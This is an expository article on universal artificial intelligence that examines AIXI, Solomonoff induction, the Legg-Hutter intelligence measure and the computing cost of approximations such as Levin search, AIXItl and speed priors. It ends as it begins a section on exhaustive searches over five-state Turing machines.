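# Resource-Bounded Intelligence: Is Exhaustive Search Over All Programs a Sound Model?

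## What does it mean to model intelligence as a search over all programs?

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would learn and act in a world it knows nothing about beforehand. The theory centres on AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a candidate description of its surroundings. It gives shorter programs more weight, discards programs that disagree with its observations, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the programs that remain.

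Hutter built AIXI by combining two older theories. It weights programs by length, as in Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, and plans using sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions whose effects unfold over many steps. In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg turned this combination into a numerical measure of intelligence, on which AIXI has the highest possible score.

No computer can run AIXI exactly, and the brute-force procedures that approximate it are far too slow to use. Real agents also have limited energy, data and time, and they can't undo some of their mistakes. Researchers therefore disagree about what the theory is good for.

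### Programs and their lengths

Here, a program is a finite string of bits that a computer reads as instructions. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, given enough time and memory. Its mathematical version, the universal Turing machine, has unlimited memory. Choosing a particular universal machine $U$ fixes the language for writing programs, so every program has a definite length in bits.

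The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest program that makes $U$ produce it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the example of a string of a trillion zeros. A very short program can print it by looping, so its complexity is low. A long string of coin flips almost never has a program much shorter than itself. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than that, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits.

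A different universal machine would give different lengths, though only by up to a constant, namely the length of the program that translates between the two machines. (For agents that constant turns out to matter more than it does for predictors.)

### From length to probability

Suppose someone feeds $U$ with coin flips in place of a written program. The chance that the flips happen to spell out one particular program of length $\ell$ is $2^{-\ell}$. Solomonoff took the prior probability of some data $x$ to be the chance that $U$, fed in this way, prints something that begins with $x$:

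$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

In this formula for the universal prior, the asterisk stands for any continuation. Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's starting weight, and no program that fits the data starts at zero. Usually, no program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights from exceeding 1. Some texts give each hypothesis $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$ instead of summing over programs. According to *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), the two forms agree up to a constant factor when the task is to predict a sequence.

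For example, when an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. But Legg and Hutter point out that the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k = 1$ to $4$, and then 58. Suppose that on $U$ the program for the even numbers takes 10 bits and the program for the polynomial takes 15. (Real programs would be longer, but only the difference in length affects the ratio of their weights.) Their weights are then 1/1,024 and 1/32,768, a ratio of 32 to 1. If these were the only two candidates, the even numbers would have a probability of about 97% and the polynomial about 3%.

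The programs' lengths set that starting ratio, and the four numbers seen so far don't change it, because both programs fit them perfectly. If the fifth number is 10, it rules out the polynomial. If it is 58, it rules out the even-number program and raises the polynomial's probability from 3% to 100%, even though the polynomial is the longer program.

Solomonoff induction applies this same updating to all programs, infinitely many of which fit any finite stretch of data. A hypothesis may also be a program that computes probabilities, and a surprising observation then reduces its weight without eliminating it. Solomonoff proved that the resulting predictions converge to the true probabilities if some program computes them.

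### Environments, policies and rewards

Prediction alone doesn't determine what to do, so the theory adds an agent that interacts with an environment in turns. On each turn the agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number measuring how good the agent's situation is. The history is the record of all turns so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action from the history, and an environment is a rule that gives the next observation and reward from the history and the latest action. Either rule may involve chance.

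Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. The policy "always guess one" therefore earns an average of 50 cents a round, and "always guess two" earns 25. An average that weights each outcome by its probability is called an expected value. A policy's value in an environment is the expected total reward it will collect there.

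Comparing agents by total reward requires deciding how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 on every turn with an agent that explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2 per turn, and then earns 1.0 on every turn after that. After 100 turns, the first agent leads by 90 to 36. The explorer draws level at turn 640, and after 1,000 turns it leads by 936 to 900.

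Discounting is the standard way to fix that. A reward $i$ turns in the future gets multiplied by $\gamma^i$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 that lies ten turns ahead has a present value of about 0.42, and at a hundred turns ahead barely 0.004. In symbols, the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is

$$V_\mu^\pi = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbf{E}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^i r_i\Big), \qquad \Gamma = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^i,$$

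where $r_i$ is the reward on turn $i$, $\mathbf{E}$ takes the expected value, and dividing by $\Gamma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1 when each reward lies in that range. There are other ways to keep the total finite. One can give the agent a last turn $m$ and add up plain rewards until then, or, as Legg and Hutter prefer, admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.

### The AIXI formula

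If the agent knew its environment $\mu$, finding the best action would be a matter of calculation. Write $h$ for the history, $a$ for an action, and $e$ for a percept, meaning an observation and a reward $r$ together. The best achievable value then satisfies

$$V(h) = \max_a \sum_e \mu(e \mid h, a)\,\big[\,r + V(hae)\,\big]$$

The formula takes the maximum over actions, which the agent controls, and averages over percepts, which it doesn't, weighting each percept by its probability. The maximum and the average alternate because the agent sees each percept before it picks its next action. The agent has to look past its next reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives the example of a chess player whose only reward comes when it wins a game. An agent that maximised only its next reward would play very badly.

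AIXI is what results when the universal prior takes the place of the known $\mu$. With $k$ for the current turn and $m$ for the last one, AIXI's action is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,e_1\dots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- The last sum runs over every program $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, outputs exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. Those percepts include the ones the agent has already received, so a program that gets the past wrong contributes nothing. Each of the others contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$.
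- The bracket is the reward collected from now until the end along one imagined future.
- Each $\sum_e$ averages over what the environment might send back, and each $\max_a$ assumes that the agent will act as well as it can once it has seen that.
- The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the action that starts the best plan. The agent takes it, receives a real percept, and the whole calculation begins again one turn later.

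AIXI explores even though its formula has no term for curiosity. For example, the earlier programs of 10 and 15 bits could describe worlds with two levers. Lever A gives a reward of 0.5 every time in both worlds. Lever B gives nothing in the 10-bit world and 1 in the 15-bit world. Pulling B once reveals which world is real, but 32 times out of 33 the agent loses the 0.5 it would have got from A. One time out of 33, it gains an extra 0.5 on that turn and every turn after it. On average, trying B is worthwhile if more than 32 turns remain, counting the current one, and a mistake if fewer do. AIXI makes this trade-off across all programs at once. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose fourteen authors include Hutter and Legg, notes that the agent explores only where it expects the knowledge to be useful, and stops once it is sure enough.

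AIXI is a specification, although people often mistakenly describe it as a program that runs all other programs. Its formula defines an action without giving a method for finding it, much as "the shortest route through these fifty cities" defines a route. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in a mixture environment, which is the weighted average of all the environments under consideration. The procedures that do enumerate programs are separate objects. Hutter's own AIXI*tl*, for instance, tries out candidate programs for the agent up to a length $l$, with at most $t$ steps of computing each, and needs time on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ per turn. AIXI itself has no running time, so objections to the amount of computation that enumeration requires apply to it only if someone proposes it as something to build.

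### What AIXI is best at

The central result is that no policy has a higher expected reward than AIXI when that reward is averaged over all computable environments, each weighted by the universal prior. Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, and they add that AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every individual environment.

The proof is almost immediate, since AIXI is by definition the policy that maximises this average. Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI can be seen as "optimal by construction", in the way that statisticians call a Bayesian gambler optimal if he starts from a reasonable prior and maximises expected winnings. He also expected AIXI to be universally optimal in some stronger sense, but he stated this as a claim, not a theorem.

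His own counterexample shows why no agent can do best in every environment. It uses two environments in which the first action determines every reward. In one, action 1 leads to a reward of 1 on every turn forever, and action 0 leads to a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the consequences are swapped. Whichever action an agent picks without knowing which environment it faces, it would collect nothing in one of them, where a better-informed agent would collect the maximum.

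Specialized systems can also beat AIXI, because they start with knowledge of their domain. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by a newly started universal agent, though Google's driving system would do worse than that agent in environments unrelated to driving.

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all environments and strictly better in some. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments. For any policy, and any rival that would do better somewhere, there is a computable environment that gives the policy a reward of 1 forever and the rival 0 once their actions differ. The rival therefore cannot do at least as well everywhere.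 Even a policy that ignores its observations is Pareto optimal in this class, so the property does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that, contrary to an earlier conjecture, AIXI is not guaranteed to end up acting optimally in every computable environment, because some priors keep it from ever exploring enough. In 2007, Legg and Hutter had cited a more limited theorem, that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can. The theorem covers useful restricted classes, such as prediction and repeated gambles, but Leike and Hutter note that it doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments, where no policy has the required property. For that class, AIXI is still optimal on average under its own prior, but that average depends on the choice of universal machine.

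### A score for intelligence

Legg and Hutter started from an informal definition, distilled from dozens that psychologists and computer scientists had offered: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formal version gives each policy $\pi$ the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The sum runs over all computable environments $\mu$ with bounded total reward. $V_\mu^\pi$ represents the ability to achieve goals, the sum represents the wide range of environments, and the factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight.

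Legg and Hutter compared some toy agents to check whether the score ranks them sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low because it misses even the simplest regularities. One that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards after which observations scores higher, and higher still with a longer memory or the ability to look two turns ahead. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores below the simple table-keeper because it is superb in one environment of small weight and useless in nearly all the others. These orderings are plausible, but the cases are easy. Legg and Hutter were unsure about humans. They thought a person might not score that high compared with some machine learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing input from human senses.

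The measure rewards sound judgement more than results in any one case. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a story in which a man lays out twenty \$10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" at each. For the first twelve, answering "Yes" earns the note. At the thirteenth, an intelligent player says "Yes" without hesitation, and the man shoots him. A dim player who had missed the pattern might have said "No" and lived. Legg and Hutter hold that "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, because it was the best one given what the player knew and a preference for simple explanations. Their definition depends heavily on that preference, which some dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data.

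AIXI gets the top score on $\Upsilon$ because it is defined as the best policy in a weighted blend of all environments. Expected values add up, so a policy's value in that blend equals the weighted sum of its values in the individual environments, which is its $\Upsilon$ score. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the result "not surprising". Legg and Hutter also acknowledged that they derived $\Upsilon$ from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had constructed to mirror the AIXI equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that it is intelligent. The case for that depends on whether $\Upsilon$ measures what people mean by intelligence.

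### Definition, upper bound, recipe

Writers on the subject use AIXI as a definition of intelligence, an upper bound on it, or a recipe for building it, and these uses are easy to confuse. An objection can defeat one use without affecting the others. If enumerating programs takes longer than the age of the universe, a recipe based on enumeration fails, but a definition is unaffected. If an agent's score varies greatly with the choice of universal machine, that is a problem for the definition and for any bound stated in terms of the score.

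Legg and Hutter's paper gives the clearest defence of the ideal as a definition, by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, which nobody can check in full, and then test real sequences for as many regularities as they can. If they instead defined a random sequence as one that passes their tests, sequences built to fool the tests would count as random. Legg and Hutter argue that we should likewise define intelligence cleanly and accept that any test of it will be approximate.

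Others had included limited resources in their definitions of intelligence. Ray Kurzweil wrote of using limited resources optimally, and Pei Wang of adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter call such clauses "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that the clauses are superfluous if every real agent has limits anyway, and wrong if a new kind of computer removed the limits, since it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. The rat example is persuasive, but the claim that the clauses are superfluous is less so. In their framework, the environment does not change until the agent acts, so an agent that ponders each action for a century gets the same score as one that gives the same answers at once. The limits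 of real agents therefore do not automatically affect the score.

Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as an upper bound that they expect increasingly powerful systems to approach. The bound applies only to the weighted average. They grant that a specialised system, such as a large neural network, may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, and that a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data. Leike and Hutter prove that computable policies can come as close to the bound as desired. Their proof uses a lookup table that stores AIXI's actions for a fixed number of initial turns and allows any actions afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a table covering 100 turns falls short of AIXI's score by at most about 0.6% of the full score range. The proof shows that such a table exists, but not how to fill it in.

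The boldest use of the model is as a recipe for building intelligent systems. Genewein and colleagues concede that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and they compare it to thermodynamics, which does not directly yield instructions for building a combustion engine. Yet they take seriously the view that training a large model to predict enormous amounts of text is a resource-bounded approximation to universal prediction, and that adding search and planning would supply the other half of AIXI. They call their arguments for this view "neither complete nor conclusive". Even if the view is right, the recipe it suggests does not involve enumerating programs.

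## How much computing time do the versions that could run need?

The halting problem is the reason no algorithm can compute AIXI's actions. The problem is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide every case. Some cases are easy. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes two tiny machines that never stop, one that writes 1s along its tape forever and one that moves back and forth between the same two cells.

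His argument works by contradiction. Suppose a program $H$ could always determine whether another program halts. Someone could then write a program $D$ that runs $H$ on $D$'s own code, then runs forever if $H$ outputs "halts" and stops if $H$ outputs "runs forever". $H$ is wrong about $D$ in both cases, so $H$ can't exist.

The universal prior runs into this problem because it adds up the weights of all programs whose output begins with the data. A computer can run more and more programs side by side and add each program's weight once its output begins with the data. The total never falls, and it approaches the right value. But at any moment, many programs are still running and have printed nothing. Suppose the total so far is 1/10,000 and one of these programs is 10 bits long, with a weight of 1/1,024. If it ever prints the data, the total will rise more than tenfold, and no general method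 can determine whether it will.

### Computing in the limit

A quantity is limit computable if some program can keep producing guesses that eventually settle on the right value. The halting problem is limit computable. One method starts with the guess "runs forever", runs the program in question, and switches to "halts" if it stops. This method changes its guess at most once and always ends up right. But no program can compute, for every program, a time after which the guess will never change, because waiting until then and reading off the guess would solve the halting problem.

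In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that any ideal agent needs to be limit computable, since an ordinary computer can't approximate anything harder to compute. Hutter had written in 2003 that AIXI met this standard because an algorithm could produce a sequence of actions that converged to AIXI's, though extremely slowly. Leike and Hutter found two obstacles to this.

The first is ties. If two actions have the same value, either will do, but a computer can't confirm the tie by calculating their values more and more precisely, because two values that agree to a million digits may still differ in the next one. The computer's guess about which action is better may therefore keep switching forever.

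The second obstacle comes from Hutter's original definition of AIXI for an infinite future, which counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. Some programs in the universal prior stop producing output, as if the world had ended. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1, after which the world ends, while another earns 0.01 and then nothing, in a world that continues forever. Under this definition, AIXI prefers the second action. Applying the definition also requires judging whether a program will keep producing output forever, which is harder than judging whether it halts. The same difficulty affects prediction. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that Solomonoff's standard predictions are limit computable, but stop being so if one removes the programs with finite output.

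Both obstacles can be removed. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best one doesn't need to detect ties, and a definition that counts every reward, including rewards in worlds that end, removes the need to determine which worlds last forever. With both changes, Leike and Hutter obtain a limit-computable agent with an infinite horizon. The margin can shrink towards zero as the agent gets older, so the agent gives up little expected reward. Their proof that the original infinite-horizon AIXI is not limit computable covers particular choices of universal machine, whereas their proof that AIXI is not computable covers all of them.

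The second proof supposes that AIXI's policy is computable. Someone could then write an environment that runs the policy and gives a reward of 0 for as long as the agent follows it, then 1 on every turn after the agent first departs from it. AIXI would keep receiving 0 and would come to expect almost nothing. But this environment is one of the programs in the prior, with a starting weight of, say, one in a million, and its weight never falls below that because it has predicted every reward correctly. Departing from the policy is therefore worth at least a millionth of the maximum reward. Once AIXI expects less than that from following the policy, its best action is to depart, which contradicts the assumption that it was already following its best policy.

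Planning is the less difficult half of AIXI. If the agent knew its environment, and that environment were computable and never ended, it could find an action within $\varepsilon$ of the best by looking ahead until the remaining discounted rewards were too small to matter. The calculation is impossible because the agent is uncertain which of all possible programs describes its environment. Limit computability does not solve this in practice, because the agent has to act on a particular turn, when its current guess may still be wrong. Getting an actual running time requires limiting how long each program may run.

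### Universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a way to do this for problems whose solutions are easy to check. His method, universal search, runs all programs in parallel, gives shorter programs more time, and stops when one of them produces a solution that passes the check. For example, the task might be to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. If a program outputs 83 and 97, one multiplication is enough to check the answer.

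*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes a version that works on an ordinary computer by running the programs one after another. It proceeds in phases with budgets of 2 steps, then 4, then 8, and so on. In a phase with a budget of $T$ steps, each program of length $\ell$ runs for $T/2^{\ell}$ steps, and programs too long to get one step don't run until a later phase. If no program solves the problem, the next phase restarts them all from the beginning.

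| Phase | Total budget | Steps for each 10-bit program | Steps for each 20-bit program | Steps for each 40-bit program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | none | none |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1,024 | 1 | none |
| 40 | about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | about 1.1 billion | about 1 million | 1 |
| 50 | about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | about 1.1 billion | 1,024 |

The budget is sufficient because the fractions $2^{-\ell}$, like the weights in the universal prior, add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality).

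Now suppose that some program of length $\ell$ solves the problem in $t$ steps, including the time to check its answer. The search finds that solution once $T/2^{\ell}$ reaches $t$, which means once $T$ reaches $2^{\ell} \cdot t$. The earlier phases add little, since $2 + 4 + \dots + T = 2T - 2$, less than twice the last budget. If the last budget is exactly large enough, the whole search takes fewer than $2^{\ell+1} \cdot t$ steps, a derivation that Chedid credits to Solomonoff. Because budgets double, the last one may also overshoot by up to a factor of two. A version that runs the programs truly in parallel, and so never restarts them, has the simpler bound

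$$\text{search time} \le 2^{\ell} \cdot t$$

For a solver that needs 1,000 steps and is 40 bits long, the bound is about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ steps. If the solver is 100 bits long, the bound is about $1.3 \times 10^{33}$. Both solvers are equally fast once found, so the gap comes entirely from the 60 extra bits. Even 100 bits is short, about the space taken up by a dozen characters of ordinary text. For a solver of one kilobyte, or 8,192 bits, the bound is about $10^{2469}$ steps.

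The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so the search finishes no later than the smallest of these bounds. Adding one bit to a program's length raises its bound as much as doubling its running time. The bound for a 60-bit program that solves the problem in 10 steps is therefore about ten thousand times higher than the bound for the 40-bit program that takes 1,000. A program that just prints the answer also solves the problem, and if the answer is short enough, that program may be the first to succeed.

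Universal search needs a check to determine when to stop, and the check has to be fast because the search may need to run it many times. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give current examples of tasks with a check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, or proving a theorem when a proof checker is available. They acknowledge that most real problems also involve uncertainty that has to be reduced using data. An agent usually can't check an action before taking it, so universal search is not yet a replacement for AIXI.

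### Searching for proofs instead

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, tried to remove the need to check answers and the factor of $2^{\ell}$. His algorithm checks programs instead of answers, by searching for a proof that some program $p$ meets a formal specification of the problem on every input and that its running time on input $x$ never exceeds a bound $t_p(x)$.

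Three processes run side by side. One, with 10% of the computing time, goes through all possible proofs and adds each program that it can certify to a list. Another, also with 10%, calculates how long the listed programs could take on the input at hand. The third, with the remaining 80%, runs the program with the lowest time bound found so far, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, changing to a better program whenever one turns up. For any program $p$ with a suitable proof, the total time is at most

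$$5 \cdot t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the bound $t_p(x)$, and $c_p$ and $d_p$ don't depend on the input. The 5 comes from the third process. Because it doubles its run length each time, it may use up to four times $t_p(x)$ steps before a run is long enough, and with 80% of the computer's time, that takes $4/0.8 = 5$ times as long.

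Hutter illustrates the result with an algorithm for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices, or tables of numbers. The standard method takes about $2n^3$ steps, and a known faster one takes a constant times $n^{2.81}$. Nobody knew whether a method taking a constant times $n^2 \log n$ steps existed. If one exists and has a proof of the required kind, Hutter's algorithm is at most about five times slower than that method on large enough matrices, even if nobody has discovered the method.

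The additive cost $c_p$ is $40 \cdot 2^{L+1}$ times a further factor for checking proofs, where $L$ is the length of the proof in bits. If the proof took only 1,000 bits, the space of 125 characters of text, $c_p$ would be about $10^{303}$ steps even without the checking factor. This cost doesn't grow with the matrices, but it becomes a negligible share of the total only when they are large enough that the multiplication itself takes far more than $10^{303}$ steps.

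The factor $d_p$ is also enormous, but it multiplies only the time needed to calculate the bound. That time is often tiny, since working out $n^{2.81}$ is much quicker than multiplying the matrices. A huge multiplying factor returns for problems such as finding the travelling salesman's shortest route, where programs provably find the answer but no good bound on their running time is easy to calculate. Hutter concedes that for poorly specified problems the theorem "does not help at all". Driving a car and looking after a child seem to be such problems, unless someone first formally defines what doing them well means.

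### AIXItl

AIXI*tl* is Hutter's attempt to apply proof search to agents. He first considered the more obvious approach of keeping AIXI's formula but restricting the prior to environments that a program of at most $l$ bits can compute in at most $t$ steps. To plan, the resulting agent would still have to try every sequence of actions and percepts. Hutter observed that in chess it would be guaranteed to play only as well as opponents that use the same brute-force planning, which are very poor players under reasonable time limits.

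AIXI*tl* therefore searches over programs for the agent, not programs for the environment. On each turn, a candidate program must produce an action and a rating of how much reward it will earn from then on. A rating is useful only if it is not inflated, so each candidate needs a proof that its rating never exceeds its true expected reward under the universal prior. That expected reward is incomputable, but a program can compute a lower bound on it, for instance by adding up rewards from the environment programs it has had time to run. The algorithm works as follows.

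1. Generate every string of $l_P$ bits and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overrates itself.
2. Discard all programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. On each turn, run every remaining program on the history so far for up to $t$ steps. A program that hasn't answered by then gets a rating of 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest rating, receive the next percept, and return to step 3.

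Hutter calls this a "best vote" rather than a majority vote. If one program outputs "turn left" with a rating of 0.4 and another outputs "turn right" with a rating of 0.6, AIXI*tl* turns right, even if a thousand lower-rated programs also output "turn left". A third program might have an excellent plan but be unable to show that it is good. Its rating might then be 0, and AIXI*tl* would ignore it.

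With $t = 1{,}000$ and $l = 100$, running up to $2^l$ programs for $t$ steps each again takes about $10^{33}$ steps per turn. Before the first turn, generating and checking the proofs takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps. This is usually the larger of the two numbers, because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program. With proofs of 1,000 bits, it is around $10^{307}$ steps.

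Hutter proved that AIXI*tl* is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any agent program of at most $l$ bits and $t$ steps per turn that has a proof of the required length. This means that after every possible history, AIXI*tl*'s rating is at least as high as the other program's. The theorem therefore compares the ratings that the programs can justify rather than the rewards they would collect. Hutter noted that a program might choose good actions quickly but take unreasonably long to justify them. He doubted that a sophisticated agent's ability to choose well could be completely separate from its ability to justify its choices, but he had no proof of this.

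He also noted a problem with changing programs from turn to turn. The program with the highest rating on one turn may have to continue a strategy that a different program began, just as a chess player who takes over another player's game midway may not understand the plan behind the position. The problem is small when the agent's life divides into separate episodes, such as complete games, and larger when success depends on a long plan.

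AIXI*tl* also uses about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per turn, while the agents it is compared with are limited to $t$. Hutter would have preferred an agent that used at most $t$ steps and was at least as intelligent as every other agent with that limit, but he suspected that no such agent exists. The theorem does not compare AIXI*tl* with what a well-designed agent could do with $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per turn, which is a serious weakness if the theorem is meant to show that AIXI*tl* uses computing time well.

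### Making slow programs less probable

Another way to bring in computing time is to count it as part of a program's complexity. Levin's measure, written $Kt$, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p, x)\}$$

Here $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to produce $x$. A 40-bit program that takes 1,000 steps has a cost of $40 + \log_2 1{,}000$, or about 50. Universal search tries programs roughly in order of this cost, and the search time is two to the power of the cost, which for this program is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$.

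Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, $K^t(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ within $t$ steps. If a short program for the digits of $\pi$ is too slow to meet the limit, $K^t$ is the length of the shortest program that is fast enough, which may be longer. As the limit rises, $K^t$ falls towards ordinary Kolmogorov complexity. Unlike ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, $K^t$ is computable, because a computer can stop each program after $t$ steps.

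The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used a similar idea to change the prior. Schmidhuber (2002) objected that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which doesn't fit the usual idea of simplicity. He proposed a speed prior, which gives low probability to data that no program can produce quickly. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, compared it with a variant of their own. Up to a constant factor, the two are

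$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}, \qquad S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

where $S_{\text{Fast}}$ is Schmidhuber's prior, $S_{Kt}$ is the variant, and the sums run over all programs that produce $x$. Suppose a 10-bit program takes a million steps to produce the data and a 15-bit program takes a thousand. The universal prior favours the shorter program by 32 to 1. $S_{Kt}$ favours the faster one by about 31 to 1. $S_{\text{Fast}}$ weights them almost equally, because it penalises each bit of length twice.

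Filan and colleagues then asked how well these priors predict and how long they take to compute. They focused mainly on data that a program can generate in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. They proved that if such data involve no chance, the number of errors made by a predictor using either prior grows only with the logarithm of the length. For data that do involve chance, they showed that $S_{Kt}$ does nearly as well as a predictor that knows the true probabilities, with an extra loss of at most the order of $\sqrt{n \log n}$ over $n$ predictions. They left open whether $S_{\text{Fast}}$ has a similar guarantee.

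| | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Proven upper limit on computing time, any data | exponential | doubly exponential |
| The same, for data that a program generates in polynomial time without chance | polynomial | exponential |
| Computable in polynomial time on all data? | no | no |

In exponential time, each added bit of data multiplies the number of steps. In doubly exponential time, each added bit multiplies the exponent. Ignoring the smaller terms, the worst-case limit for a 20-bit string is about $10^{14}$ steps for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ and a number of steps with more than 300,000 digits for $S_{Kt}$. $S_{Kt}$ has the better guarantee for prediction but is much harder to compute, at least by known methods.

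Filan and colleagues proved the result in the last row of the table with an argument much like the one against a computable AIXI. If a computer could work out the prior in polynomial time, it could generate a sequence in polynomial time by always choosing the bit that the prior makes less likely. A predictor using the prior would get every bit wrong. But the sequence belongs to the class on which the predictor is supposed to make very few errors, so the prior can't be computed in polynomial time. A predictor that learns every sequence in a class of this kind can't belong to the class itself, so restricting the hypotheses to fast programs doesn't make the predictor fast.

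Quantum computers might reduce the computing time. Catt and Hutter describe a quantum algorithm for the speed prior that needs roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, and another that is exponentially faster but gives a cruder approximation. The main limitation they report is that the probabilities are often so small that the error exceeds the result unless the computer repeats the calculation many times.

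### Optimal up to a constant

Computer scientists usually judge an algorithm by how its running time grows with the size of the problem, ignoring constant factors. By this standard universal search is optimal, since the factor $2^{\ell}$ depends on the solver and not on the particular problem. The convention is harmless when the constants are small, but Hutter himself warned that it can be "severely misleading", because a constant may just as well be $10^{42}$.

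For example, suppose a 100-bit program can solve a problem of size $n$ in $n^2$ steps. Universal search would need about $2^{100} \cdot n^2$ steps. A naive method that tries all $2^n$ possible answers is quicker until $n = 114$, where universal search overtakes it because its running time grows more slowly. At that size, both methods need more than $10^{34}$ steps, so the naive method is quicker for every problem that anybody could actually solve by either method.

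The convention can even make an absurd algorithm look as good as a merely impractical one. Hutter discusses a procedure called SIMPLE, which lists all programs and gives the first one every second step, the next one every second step of those left over, and so on. If the list is in order of length, a 40-bit program may be around number $2^{40}$ and would then get one step in $2^{2^{40}}$, a number with more than 300 billion digits. But universal search is itself a program on that list, and SIMPLE gives it a fixed share of the steps. SIMPLE is therefore slower than universal search by only a constant factor, and if one is optimal up to a constant, so is the other.

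The theorems still show that a single method can eventually keep pace with every specialised one, and Hutter notes that others have applied universal search successfully when they handled it with care. The constant also depends on the length of the solver, which can be reduced. Each 10 bits saved makes the search about a thousand times shorter. Achille and Soatto see learning from past problems as a way to describe new solvers more briefly.

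## How far could real hardware and energy carry an exhaustive search?

Researchers have run exhaustive searches over very small programs, and these show how quickly the work grows. The most thorough one covers every five-state Turing machine.

### All the five-state machines

A Turing machine reads and writes 0s and 1s on an endless tape, one cell at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, and a table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next for each combination of state and symbol. A five-state machine's table has ten entries. Each entry can be any of the 20 combinations of 2 symbols, 2 directions and 5 next states, or a blank that halts the machine, which gives 21 possible values. There are therefore $21^{10}$, or 16,679,880,978,201, machines, and specifying one of them takes about 44 bits.

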